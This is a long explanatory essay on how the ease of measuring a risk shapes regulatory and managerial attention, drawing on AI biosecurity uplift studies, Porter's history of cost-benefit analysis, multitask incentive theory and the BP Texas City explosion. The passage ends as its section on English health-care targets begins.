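# How Measurability Steers Regulatory Attention in Risk Governance

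## Laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and the question of measurement

Risk governance is the set of rules, institutions and voluntary commitments by which a society decides which risks to reduce and how. The people who make these decisions rely on numbers, such as deaths per year or failures per thousand hours of operation, but some risks are much harder to quantify than others. A risk's measurability is how readily people can put a number on it that others will accept, given the instruments and records of the time. Measurability may affect which risks get attention, so that a regulator or a company might neglect a large risk that nobody has measured and act on a smaller one that somebody has. Whether this happens is a question for any institution that manages risk, including those now dealing with artificial intelligence (AI). Developers and governments worry that AI models will help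 people make biological weapons, and some researchers think that ordinary laboratory accidents get too little attention as a result.

AI developers can report more about the risk of deliberate misuse than about the risk of laboratory accidents. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to AI completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. A developer can quote that result, but would struggle to find a matching figure for how many laboratory workers AI advice has exposed to a pathogen by mistake, or has saved from exposure. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research institute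 GovAI, proposes a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses, which suggests that no central count exists yet, although individual laboratories may well keep their own records.

### Accidents and misuse

Specialists divide the prevention of biological harm into two fields, biosafety and biosecurity. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines biosafety as the principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release. One example is a ventilated cabinet that draws infectious droplets away from a technician's face. Biosecurity measures, such as an inventory that shows when a vial has gone missing, protect and control the same materials to prevent theft, misuse or deliberate release.

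A technician who pricks her finger with a needle while drawing blood from a vial has had a laboratory accident, while a colleague who takes the same vial home intending to infect people is deliberately misusing it.

Sources differ on which borderline cases count as laboratory accidents, and this affects any tally of them. For WHO, an "accident" must cause actual harm, while an "incident" only needs the potential to expose someone or release something. A technician who breathes in droplets from a culture and comes to no harm has therefore had an incident, not an accident. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) confines biosafety to harm from legitimate research, whereas GovAI also points to accidents inside illicit weapons programmes. The broad sense of "laboratory accident", an unintended exposure, infection or release arising from laboratory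 work for any purpose, covers all of these cases.

The two fields also share much of their equipment and procedure. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the stages of a malicious project with those of a legitimate experiment. Both begin with an idea, pass through planning, the purchase of materials and physical handling, and can end in a release. Some safeguards work on both paths and others on only one, so a policy written with terrorists in mind, such as strict tracking of dangerous materials, may also reduce accidents. Policymakers may therefore be reducing a risk that they seldom discuss.

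### Uplift, proxies and thresholds

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task when they add AI to the tools they already have. Suppose 10 in 100 beginners can keep a dish of cells alive using the internet, and 15 in 100 can do so using the internet and an AI model. The uplift is five percentage points. It can also be expressed as a risk ratio of 1.5, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

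Uplift matters to biosecurity as a proxy for harm. Researchers cannot ethically ask beginners to make a dangerous virus and count how many succeed. Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues instead worked towards making a virus that causes no disease, so readers have to judge how well success at that task predicts success with a harmful virus.

A capability threshold turns a measurement of this sort into a commitment by setting a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks, sets its "High" threshold for biology at the point where a model would give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. The company promises not to release such a model without safeguards against misuse.

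### Probability and severity

WHO defines risk as the likelihood of an incident combined with the severity of the harm it would cause, and gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus. The vial is a hazard anywhere, but how much risk it poses depends on what people do with it and where.

The simplest way to combine the two parts is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

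Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that infects one worker, and a region has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of an attack that infects a thousand people. Each risk comes to 0.1 expected infections a year. Few people would treat the two alike, and there are decent reasons not to, since a large outbreak can overwhelm hospitals. But the equal totals show why a ranking of risks needs to include both probability and severity. GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually lower in consequence, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. An accident can be more severe than usual if the infection spreads to the surrounding community.

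A proxy for risk can track probability and miss severity. Uplift relates to only part of the probability. For an attack to happen, someone must want to attack, obtain the materials, succeed at the laboratory work and release the product. A trial of novices measures only success at the laboratory work. If AI doubles the success rate, the risk ratio is 2 whether the chance of an attack rises from one in a million to two in a million or from one in ten to two in ten. Because the test virus is harmless, the result provides no information about how severe an attack would be.

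Earlier editions of the WHO *Laboratory biosafety manual* sorted microbes into risk groups and laboratories into containment levels, and the foreword to the fourth edition acknowledges that readers came to assume a direct match between the two. A risk group summarises a microbe's properties. It is a fair guide to how bad an infection could be, but a poor one to how likely a given worker is to catch it, because that depends on the procedure and the worker's competence. This omission matters because a review of recent laboratory infections cited in the manual found that human factors, rather than failures of engineered safeguards, caused most of them.

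### Three claims that need separate tests

The complaint that AI biosecurity overlooks accidents because they are hard to measure sounds like a single thesis. It contains three:

1. Attention follows metrics. Institutions give more attention to risks that have accepted numbers than to comparable risks that lack them.
2. AI biosecurity relies on uplift metrics. Measurements of how much AI helps a would-be attacker decide what developers and governments do.
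3. Accidents are neglected because of this. AI governance gives accidents less attention than they deserve, and their lack of a comparable metric is the reason.

Showing that well-measured risks get plenty of attention would not establish that attention follows metrics. Those risks might get attention because they are large. They might also have good metrics because someone was already worried and paid for the measuring, in which case metrics follow attention. Better evidence would be a pair of risks of similar size, only one of which has been measured, or a metric that appeared for an unrelated reason and then led to more money, staff or rules.

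Sometimes the preference for measurable risks is written policy. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It may place a capability that cannot yet be "rigorously measured" in a separate research category, where it says it will work on better measurements. In this case, the lack of a metric reduces the attention a capability gets but does not eliminate it.

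Developers rely on uplift only if they write their thresholds in terms of it and the results then change what they do. The wording is easy to check. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is plainly about uplift, but its "Critical" threshold is only partly so, since a model would also cross it by completing the whole production of a biological threat through connected equipment, with no person to assist. It is harder to establish whether results affect decisions. A company could commission an uplift study, find the answer inconclusive and add safeguards anyway on the advice of its experts. The study would then have had little influence on the decision, even if the published report featured it prominently.

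The claim about accidents is the hardest to support, because it asserts both that they are neglected and why. Accidents are neglected if they get less attention than their risk warrants, not merely less than misuse gets. GovAI reports that assessments of AI-related biological risk have "largely focused on intentional misuse", but whether that emphasis is mistaken depends on how large each risk is, which is disputed. Older institutions also already address laboratory safety. WHO published the first edition of its biosafety manual in 1983, and Batalis lists several American oversight schemes that govern laboratory work with dangerous organisms. The claim can therefore be at most that AI governance neglects accidents, or that the older institutions have not caught up with AI.

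OpenAI's criteria suggest explanations other than measurability for why accidents are left out. The company defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A technician's infected finger falls far below that threshold, and it is not a new kind of event either. A developer applying these criteria could exclude most accidents without considering how to measure them. To show that measurability was the cause, one would want reason to believe that a good accident metric would have changed the priorities.

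The three claims can come apart. Attention might follow metrics in most fields while severity explains the focus on misuse in this one.

### Four conditions behind "hard to measure"

People who call a risk hard to measure may mean any of four things, and the difference affects both the diagnosis and the cure.

Some risks cannot be measured with any instrument or record now available, regardless of budget. The yearly probability that a terrorist will use AI to create and release a new pathogen is probably one of them. OpenAI notes that its safeguards may have to address harms that "have never been realized", and an event that has never happened has no observed frequency. Experts can forecast the probability, but their forecasts are opinions rather than measurements.

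The usual contrast between misuse and accidents looks rather odd. GovAI calls laboratory accidents a "well-documented" source of harm, and that harm is closer to being measured than the harm from AI-assisted attacks. Misuse, however, has a convenient proxy in uplift trials. Comparing those trials with the missing count of AI-related exposures sets a proxy for harm from misuse against a direct measurement of harm from accidents. A fair comparison would use a proxy for accidents too.

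Such proxies exist, so this is a risk that could be measured but has not been. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for how well language models handle laboratory hazards. Its premise is that an undetected error in AI advice could lead to an incident. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests whether AI systems meant to operate in a physical laboratory recognise hazards and make safe decisions. Neither benchmark counts exposures, just as an uplift trial does not count attacks.

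Researchers could measure something closer to the harm than that. Participants in the novice trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 5,600 sessions in all. Hong and colleagues set out to compare success at the tasks, partial progress and time taken. Researchers running a similar trial could also log spills and torn gloves in each group, and they would already know how much activity to count them against. The trial would probably be far too small to detect a difference in infections, and harmless materials should cause none. But it seems researchers could measure how AI advice affects everyday slips.

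Risks can also go unmeasured because institutions don't look for them. Batalis points out that the United States oversees research mainly through federal funding, so the government sees much less of the research funded by other sources. She also finds no comprehensive understanding of which biological outcomes policymakers should worry about. Events are difficult to count until people agree on which ones to include.

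A risk may instead have been measured badly, with a number that is too noisy or tracks the wrong thing. Measurements of uplift can have both problems, which means good measurement does not explain uplift's place in policy. So few participants in the novice trial finished the core steps that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success with AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that strong scores on biology benchmarks may overestimate how much a model helps in a physical laboratory. Chan and colleagues add that estimates of uplift from written tests, computer-based tasks and physical laboratories should not be compared directly. Accident records can also mislead, if only because a laboratory that reports every mishap will look worse than one that reports few.

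Lastly, people may measure a risk without attaching any consequence to the result. *LabSafety Bench* appeared in October 2024, six months before the second version of OpenAI's framework. The biological thresholds in that version concern the creation of threats, so a model could give terrible advice about handling a spill without crossing any of them. OpenAI may have good reason for this, since poor advice on laboratory safety is unlikely to cause thousands of deaths, but a lack of measurements would not explain the omission.

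If nobody could measure how AI affects laboratory accidents, that would be a natural explanation for their neglect. If researchers could have measured the effect but did not, low interest in accidents may instead explain why the figures are missing. In that case, a registry would supply the count, but developers and regulators would still need a reason to act on it.

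## Why regulators under suspicion turn to numbers

Officials sometimes rely on numbers because other people do not trust their judgement. The historian Theodore Porter argued this in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a book about the accountants, actuaries and engineers who brought calculation into public decisions. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, thinks that people outside the natural sciences quantify partly because they want to be like physicists, but that they are just as much like accountants, who follow strict rules because somebody may check their work.

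### From distrust to fixed rules

Porter's argument starts with officials whose decisions cost somebody money. The losers suspect favouritism. Officials from a respected elite can reply that they have weighed the matter and know best, and people will often accept that. Officials without that standing cannot rely on this reply, because outsiders cannot tell their careful judgement from a favour to a friend.

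Regulators under suspicion can protect themselves by making decisions according to a fixed rule of calculation. Anyone can check whether they followed the rule, so they no longer have to ask for personal trust. Porter uses the term "mechanical objectivity" for trust placed in rules of calculation instead of in a person's judgement.

In return, the officials give up discretion. Porter illustrates this with income tax. A government could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, or appoint wise accountants to set each person's bill. Porter concedes that these accountants might do a better job than the tax code, but bills would vary from place to place and people would soon suspect abuse. So the authorities write rules, taxpayers' accountants look for loopholes, and the authorities write more rules.

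Once officials have promised to decide by calculation, anything the calculation omits looks like the personal preference that the rule was meant to exclude. American accountants faced this problem in the 1920s and 1930s, when their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgement. Regulators wanted uniform categories, and the accountants largely lost. An auditor may know that a legal set of accounts makes a company look better than it is, yet the printed accounts generally contain no opinion on whether the company is sound, which is what an investor would most like to know.

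### The Army Corps of Engineers

Porter's longest example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and shipping channels. The Corps worked within a system of patronage, in which the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and so rarely looked hard at its calculations. Porter notes in the book's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone. The engineers therefore had little need for standard methods.

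In 1927, according to the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), Congress told the Corps to study every major river basin in the country. The Corps made some use of costs and benefits in these studies to discipline its growing programme. Congress was less disciplined. A case study by the Cato Institute, a think tank, describes how members added projects that the Corps had never considered to a 1935 bill, and how the resulting controversy sank the whole bill. The Flood Control Act of 1936 followed. It supported federal flood-control work only if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. The test is usually written as a ratio:

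benefit-cost ratio = estimated benefits ÷ estimated costs

From then on, the Corps had to find a ratio above 1 before Congress could authorise a flood-control project.

As Porter tells it, the new standard changed little at first. But spending on water projects rose enormously, which gave more people reason to object. Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism. They argued that the Corps exaggerated the benefits by ignoring technicalities such as how demand for power varies over the day. Railroads made similar complaints about canals, which competed with them for freight. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, which had previously been cosy, and made the engineers explain how they sampled, how much freight they expected and what interest rates they assumed. The companies won few of these disputes, but after such questioning the Corps could no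 longer easily defend a decision by appealing to its own judgement.

Rival agencies caused the Corps more trouble. The Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the arid West, the Corps built dams for flood control, and on the Kings River in California both wanted to build the same one. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency was to depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. The agencies measured benefits differently, so they reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. By 1940 the planning process was out of control, and the political fight went on for more than a decade.

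The agencies tried to prevent more such fights by agreeing on methods. In 1946 their joint committee, the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee, appointed a subcommittee, which spent two years finding out what each agency did. The agencies differed over which effects to count, how to measure them, and how thoroughly to measure costs compared with benefits. The subcommittee's final report, *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), proposed uniform standards, but the committee adopted them only as a basis for the agencies to consider.

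Even analysts who agreed on every estimate could choose different projects if they used different formulas. Suppose a site could hold either a small dam that costs $10 million and brings $20 million in benefits, or a large one that costs $100 million and brings $150 million. The small dam has the higher ratio of benefits to costs, at 2 against 1.5, but the large dam has the greater net benefit, at $50 million against $10 million. The 1950 report favoured the greatest net benefit.

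Engineers developed these makeshift techniques before economists made them into a body of theory. Looking back 25 years after his book, Porter wrote that the engineers had adopted cost-benefit accounting reluctantly, since they already had firm ideas about where dams and canals belonged. When challenged, they claimed that these choices were all a matter of calculation, and their opponents then held them to that claim in hearings and in court.

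### Experts who kept their discretion

Porter contrasts the Corps with the French state engineers of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, who planned roads, bridges and canals. The French engineers also used calculations, and in 1844 one of them, Jules Dupuit, published a method for valuing a public work by what its users would be willing to pay. But because they were an elite, trained at the École Polytechnique and secure in their positions, they could use calculation to aid their judgement rather than replace it. Porter quotes the French social researcher Frédéric Le Play, who thought in 1885 that a country with a hereditary aristocracy hardly needed statistics, because its rulers had learned from childhood to govern almost by instinct.

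Professionals in Victorian Britain also resisted fixed rules. *In Numbers We Trust* (Ravetz, 1997), a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts how accountants and actuaries deflected government attempts to standardise insurance firms' accounts. Although there had already been serious scandals, they persuaded the government to rely on their skill and on private understandings, partly by arguing that too much openness would alarm the public. Suspicion was therefore not enough to produce fixed rules; the American accountants faced regulators who could impose them.

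### Putting unlike things on one scale

Engineers had to express a dam's benefits and costs in dollars to compare them. Sociologists call this commensuration, the conversion of unlike things to a single scale. Dry basements, saved crops and cheaper freight all become sums of money that an analyst can add. The formula for expected harm also puts different risks on a single scale, so a likely small accident and an unlikely large attack can get the same score.

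A common scale makes trade-offs explicit. When a supporter of irrigation and a supporter of flood control each insist that their own purpose is vital, a shared unit lets them ask how much irrigation they would give up for a given amount of flood control. It also lets people who have never seen a valley compare its dam with a hundred others.

But the scale hides any difference it does not measure. Because the 1936 Act counted benefits to anyone, a thousand dollars for a large landowner counted the same as a thousand for a struggling smallholder. The people affected cared a good deal about that difference, and Ravetz describes small and large farmers manipulating the rival agencies' analyses to suit themselves.

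Some people object to converting a loss into money at all. A family may refuse to name any price for land where its ancestors are buried, which is different from naming a very high one. An analyst can enter a figure anyway or leave the graves out, but either way the total will not show that the family refused to set a price.

### The case for numbers

Before the Corps had to defend its figures, congressmen largely voted for dams in their own districts without much scrutiny. A required calculation makes such votes harder. On the Chehalis River in Washington state, the subject of the Cato Institute case study, the Corps reported in 1944 that the proposed dams would cost 153% of their estimated benefits. Local governments asked it to look again in 1966, and none of the new dam sites had a benefit-cost ratio above 0.4. The dams were never built, although building dams was the Corps's work and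 local leaders were asking for flood control.

The basin's local Flood Authority later commissioned its own study, which in 2009 found a combined ratio of 2.02 for two dams. The study credited the dams with $300 million for removing the need to raise a nearby highway, though it was unclear whether anyone would have raised it otherwise. Without that credit, the dams would have failed the test. The Cato Institute fairly concludes that such analyses tend to favour whoever commissions them. But critics could find the $300 million because it was an item in a calculation. They would have had much less to check if the sponsors had offered only their expert opinion that the dams were worthwhile.

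Officials who rely on private judgement can also fail badly. Ravetz blames Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely on government complacency, including the failure to set up a database of affected cattle and herds. In medicine, Porter links the spread of statistical trials to American regulators' efforts to control drug companies. Regulators needed a test that did not look arbitrary, and the trials gave patients some protection against a manufacturer's confidence in its own product.

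Numbers can also correct public fear of risks that are vivid but small. Many people are more afraid of flying than of driving, although driving kills far more people per mile travelled. A regulator who followed public alarm would spend too much on the safer form of transport. Even sincere fear and accurate photographs of accidents do not show how often crashes happen.

### Where Porter's account is weaker

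Porter's theory is about binding rules of calculation, so it is compatible with strong institutions using numbers, as the French engineers did and particle physicists do. Physicists are surrounded by measurements and have plenty of prestige, but according to Porter, as Ravetz reports him, they decide whom to believe largely through personal knowledge of one another. This account seems right, but it means that counting the figures an agency publishes cannot test the theory. A test has to establish whether the agency follows the figures when its experts disagree with them.

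The theory also risks being circular. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest, and by that definition elites always keep their discretion. Testing the theory requires an independent sign of weakness, such as whether rivals can force officials to explain themselves in public. By that test the Corps was exposed from about 1940, and uniform methods came afterwards, as the theory requires. But the Corps was far from powerless, since Congress backed it and it won most of its disputes, so exposure to challenge appears to matter more than a lack of power.

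The 1936 Act fits this explanation less well because it preceded the worst of the conflict. Congress seems to have been guarding against its own habits as much as the Corps's. The same Depression-era laws brought a huge increase in spending, and a large budget requires some way to rank projects even among people who trust each other. Porter himself says that "where there is money there are bound to be numbers". Distrust and spending grew together, so the history of the Corps cannot show how much each contributed to the use of numbers.

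Fixed rules shift some discretion into the choice of inputs instead of removing it. Analysts reduce the value of future benefits by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, which somebody has to choose. At 3%, a benefit of $100 in 30 years counts as about $41 today; at 7%, it counts as about $13. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016) explains that the executive branch uses a threshold calculated at 7%, and that projects below it are uncertain to get construction funding even after Congress has authorised them. A judgement about how much the future matters can therefore decide whether a dam is built, even though it appears to be part of the arithmetic.

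Values that are hard to price can still prevail if someone with enough authority exempts them from the benefit-cost test. The Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee accepted that foreign policy or national defence might override a benefit-cost analysis, and the National Research Council notes that ecosystem restoration projects do not have to pass the test. But supporters of these values have to win an exemption that supporters of a benefit with a market price do not need.

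### What the theory predicts

If Porter is right, a body that must justify costly restrictions to sceptical outsiders, such as a food regulator that closes farms, will prefer restrictions it can defend with a published rule and an accepted number. It will add detail to the rule after a hostile hearing or a lawsuit, even when the science has not changed. Its critics will learn to argue about the inputs to the calculation. When a risk has no accepted number, the regulator will struggle to justify any measure that somebody has to pay for, unless a law or a powerful patron exempts the risk from the calculation.

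If measurability matters in the way Porter describes, neglect of unmeasured risks should appear mainly in binding and expensive rules, and it should be worse where the people who bear the cost can demand an explanation. Inexpensive measures should be less affected. The regulator could still publish advice about an unmeasured risk, or fund research on it, because few people have a reason to oppose either.

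The theory would be in doubt if regulators under sustained attack regularly kept costly restrictions in place on expert judgement alone, or if unchallenged regulators bound themselves to detailed formulas as often as those under attack.

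## How a measured task takes effort from an unmeasured one

Managers can also change what people work on by rewarding the part of a job that is easiest to count, even in an organisation that no outsider distrusts. The saying "what gets measured gets managed" describes this effect, and managers usually quote it as a reason to measure more.

### The origin of the saying

Nobody seems to have found the saying in the work of Peter Drucker, the management writer often credited with it. *Peter Drucker and Time Sheets* (2009), a blog post, describes a search for the related line "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it". The search found many citations of the line but no original. It also found a passage in which Drucker wrote that reports and procedures must never become the measure of a man's performance, so he is an unlikely author of the slogan.

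Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"* traces the idea to a 1956 paper by V. F. Ridgway. Ridgway thought numerical performance measures were useful, but that managers relied on them too heavily because they did not understand the measures' full effects. A summary of the paper by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, includes Ridgway's case of public employment interviewers whose employer judged them by the number of interviews they held. An interviewer judged this way has little reason to spend an afternoon finding one applicant a job. Ridgway also discussed problems caused by using several measures or combining them into one score.

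Ridgway's most quoted point, given in Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, is that staff are likely to treat even a figure collected purely for information as defining what matters in their job. If he was right, managers can redirect effort by collecting a figure, without paying anyone a bonus.

The journalist Simon Caulkin later summed up Ridgway's argument by saying that what gets measured gets managed, even when this is pointless and even when it harms the organisation's purpose. Quoting only the first few words turns this warning into advice, but the short version is older than Caulkin's summary. Emiliani (2000), in *The false promise of "what gets measured gets managed"*, already called it widely used and argued that it was false. In *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, the management author Tom Peters called his similar title an "old saw" and the soundest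 management advice he had heard. The advice and the warning probably circulated separately until Caulkin joined them.

### Two tasks and one bonus

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why measuring one task can harm another, which neither version of the saying does. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected test-based pay to make teachers neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills tested.

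Suppose a teacher divides her week between basic skills and curiosity. To keep things simple, suppose too that the test shows exactly how many hours she spent on basic skills, while nothing shows how many she spent on curiosity. How tired she gets depends only on her total hours. She likes her job well enough to work 40 hours for her salary alone, but each further hour is more of a burden than the last. With a bonus for each hour of basic skills, her payoff is

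payoff = salary + (bonus × hours on basic skills) − cost of total hours

If she moves an hour from curiosity to basic skills, her total hours and the burden of her work stay the same, but she earns one more bonus. She therefore gains by moving every hour, however small the bonus is.

Suppose the cost to her of working more than 40 hours, in dollars, is half the square of the extra hours. Without a bonus, she works 40 hours and does not mind how she divides them, so she agrees if the school asks for 20 hours on each task. If the school then offers $5 for each hour of basic skills, she adds hours until the next one would cost her $5, which happens at 45, and spends all 45 on basic skills. She earns $225 in bonuses at a cost of $12.50, for a net gain of $212.50. She would have gained only $100 by keeping to the even split.

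Whether the bonus helps the school depends on how much its pupils need lessons in curiosity. Suppose they need both kinds of teaching, so that the week's value in dollars is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The even split is then worth $400, and the week with the bonus is worth nothing. Any positive bonus has the same effect, so the school does best to offer none, even though its test is perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that a fixed wage is the best contract of this kind if the unmeasured task is essential and the burden on the worker depends only on total effort.

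But suppose instead that every hour of teaching is worth $10, whatever she teaches. The salary alone gives the school $400 of teaching. The bonus raises that to $450 and puts $12.50 of extra strain on the teacher, so it is worthwhile. Opponents of test-based pay therefore need to show both that teachers will neglect some lessons and that those lessons matter.

The argument also depends on the teacher having some goodwill. The fixed salary works only because she will teach curiosity without extra pay when the school asks her. If she did no unrewarded work, there would be none for the bonus to displace.

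The model fits some familiar contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. Commercial buyers often do, and they can specify and check the quality of the work more easily, so a builder has less opportunity to hurry at the expense of quality. The economists admit that homeowners may also avoid these bonuses because they often change their minds about the design, which would make a deadline meaningless. They also cite studies of electronics firms, many of which employed their own sales staff in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales. This fits the theory, though other theories of the firm might predict it too.

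### When a reward for one task helps the other

A bonus does not always drain effort from the unmeasured task. Doing one job sometimes makes another easier. Once a teacher has her pupils reading fluently, for example, it takes her less work to get them arguing about a book. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus that covers both possibilities. If the measure has no random error, it comes to

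best bonus = value of a measured hour + (value of an unmeasured hour × change in unmeasured hours for each extra measured hour)

Suppose an hour spent on basic skills is worth $10 and an hour spent on curiosity is worth $20. If each extra hour on basic skills takes a quarter of an hour from curiosity, the best bonus is $10 − $5, or $5. If it takes half an hour, the best bonus is zero. If it takes more than that, the formula gives a negative bonus, a penalty for good test results, which would be hard to enforce because a teacher could let scores fall.

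If each extra hour on basic skills leads her to spend another quarter of an hour on curiosity, the best bonus rises to $15. The school should then pay more for basic skills than they are worth on their own, because the bonus also increases the time she spends on curiosity. An institution that can measure only one of two risks could also gain if work on the measured risk made work on the other easier, as it might with safeguards that serve both biosafety and biosecurity.

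The bonus helps only if work on basic skills makes the other teaching easier for the teacher herself. It is not enough for the school to value the two skills more highly together than apart. The bonus did the most damage in the numerical example where pupils needed both.

Random error in the test is a separate reason for a smaller bonus. A teacher who dislikes risk will want compensation for pay that depends partly on luck, so the noisier the test, the more the school has to pay for the same effort. An employer can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to somebody else. The measured tasks then cannot take up the second person's time.

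### Diverted effort and false readings

In the teacher example, the test scores remain accurate. The pupils do learn more basic skills, and the harm is in what the test does not measure. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, because those who produce the figures change their behaviour. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this when explaining why British money-supply targets had failed to control inflation.

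Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Her pupils' scores no longer measured what they had learned. An auditor could discover the cheating by checking how the class had prepared for the test, but would find nothing wrong with the scores of an honest teacher who had replaced lessons that encouraged curiosity with more grammar drills. To restore those lessons, the school would have to weaken the bonus for test scores, find some other way to observe the lessons, or assign them to a different teacher.

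An organisation can report that it has met a target while neglecting work that nobody measures. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, list this as one of several possible explanations for such a report. Staff may also have manipulated the data or met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or everything may be fine. Officials who see only the reported figure cannot tell which of these has happened.

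### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, escaped through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

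Refinery managers distinguish personal safety (preventing falls and similar injuries to individual workers) from process safety (preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases). According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), BP mainly measured and rewarded personal safety. Its main measure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year. In the bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, this rate was the only safety measure and carried 10% of the weight, compared with 50% for cost targets.

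In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their best injury rate ever to the head of BP's refining business. Three workers died at the site that year, and a pipe rupture caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and spills from equipment rose from 399 a year to 607. BP counted them, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes the count as a measure the company "tracked but not managed".

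BP formed and funded an outside panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007, quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*) concluded that BP had mistakenly taken improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, but also accepted that personal safety had significantly improved. On that reading, the injury rate was a reasonable measure of injuries but a bad proxy for the risk of an explosion. Goodhart's law is therefore not the main problem here, though it may have played some part, since some workers feared retaliation for reporting safety problems.

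There is fairly direct evidence that the injury rate influenced decisions. BP's head of health and safety for refining said that senior executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Consultants whom the refinery hired before the explosion had heard much the same from staff, which makes it less likely that this explanation was just an excuse for missing a warning. Workers thought that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. The consultants observed that managers paid closer attention to individual safety because they were judged on it, whereas the results of poor maintenance might appear only after they had moved on.

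One change in the bonus formula comes close to a test of the multitask model. Until 2003 the formula included the share of process-safety tasks, such as repairs arising from a safety review, that staff had completed. This completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, after BP had removed it from the formula. The target was 90%, and the refinery's process-safety manager linked the fall to the change. BP was still measuring the rate, so measurement alone had not kept it up. This counts against the strongest reading of Ridgway's point about figures collected for information. However, the evidence comes from a single site over two years, with no similar refinery that kept the old formula for comparison.

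Cost-cutting is a serious rival explanation for the neglect. BP ordered budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and again for 2005, though the refinery's manager later won back part of the second cut. An internal review in 2002 found that maintenance spending had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and blamed the cuts for the refinery's poor condition. The multitask model may still apply, with cost-cutting as the measured task that drew effort away from maintenance. But the company may also have known that its plant was dangerous and preferred to save the money. Several internal reports had warned of a major accident, so ignorance cannot fully explain the neglect.

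The investigation cannot establish how much each cause contributed. Investigators studied Texas City because it exploded, and a refinery that also relied on injury rates but had no disaster would not have attracted the same scrutiny. The Baker panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, which suggests that the problem was not limited to Texas City. But the panel was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion.

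The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety rules, also relied on injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high rates and, as a result, paid less attention to rare catastrophes. A refinery with a low rate was therefore unlikely to be chosen for a planned inspection. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 deliberate violations of the most serious kind and fined BP $21 million. A thorough inspection beforehand might well have found many of these violations. Another obstacle was that OSHA had few inspectors trained to examine a refinery's equipment.

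### Waiting times in England

Targets in English health care provide a better test of cause because the rest of the United Kingdom did not adopt the same system. From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each trust, the local body that runs National Health Service hospitals, ambulances or other services. The rating combined results on about 50 kinds of target into one score. Managers of badly rated trusts faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also assessed performance, but attached no direct rewards or sanctions to the results.

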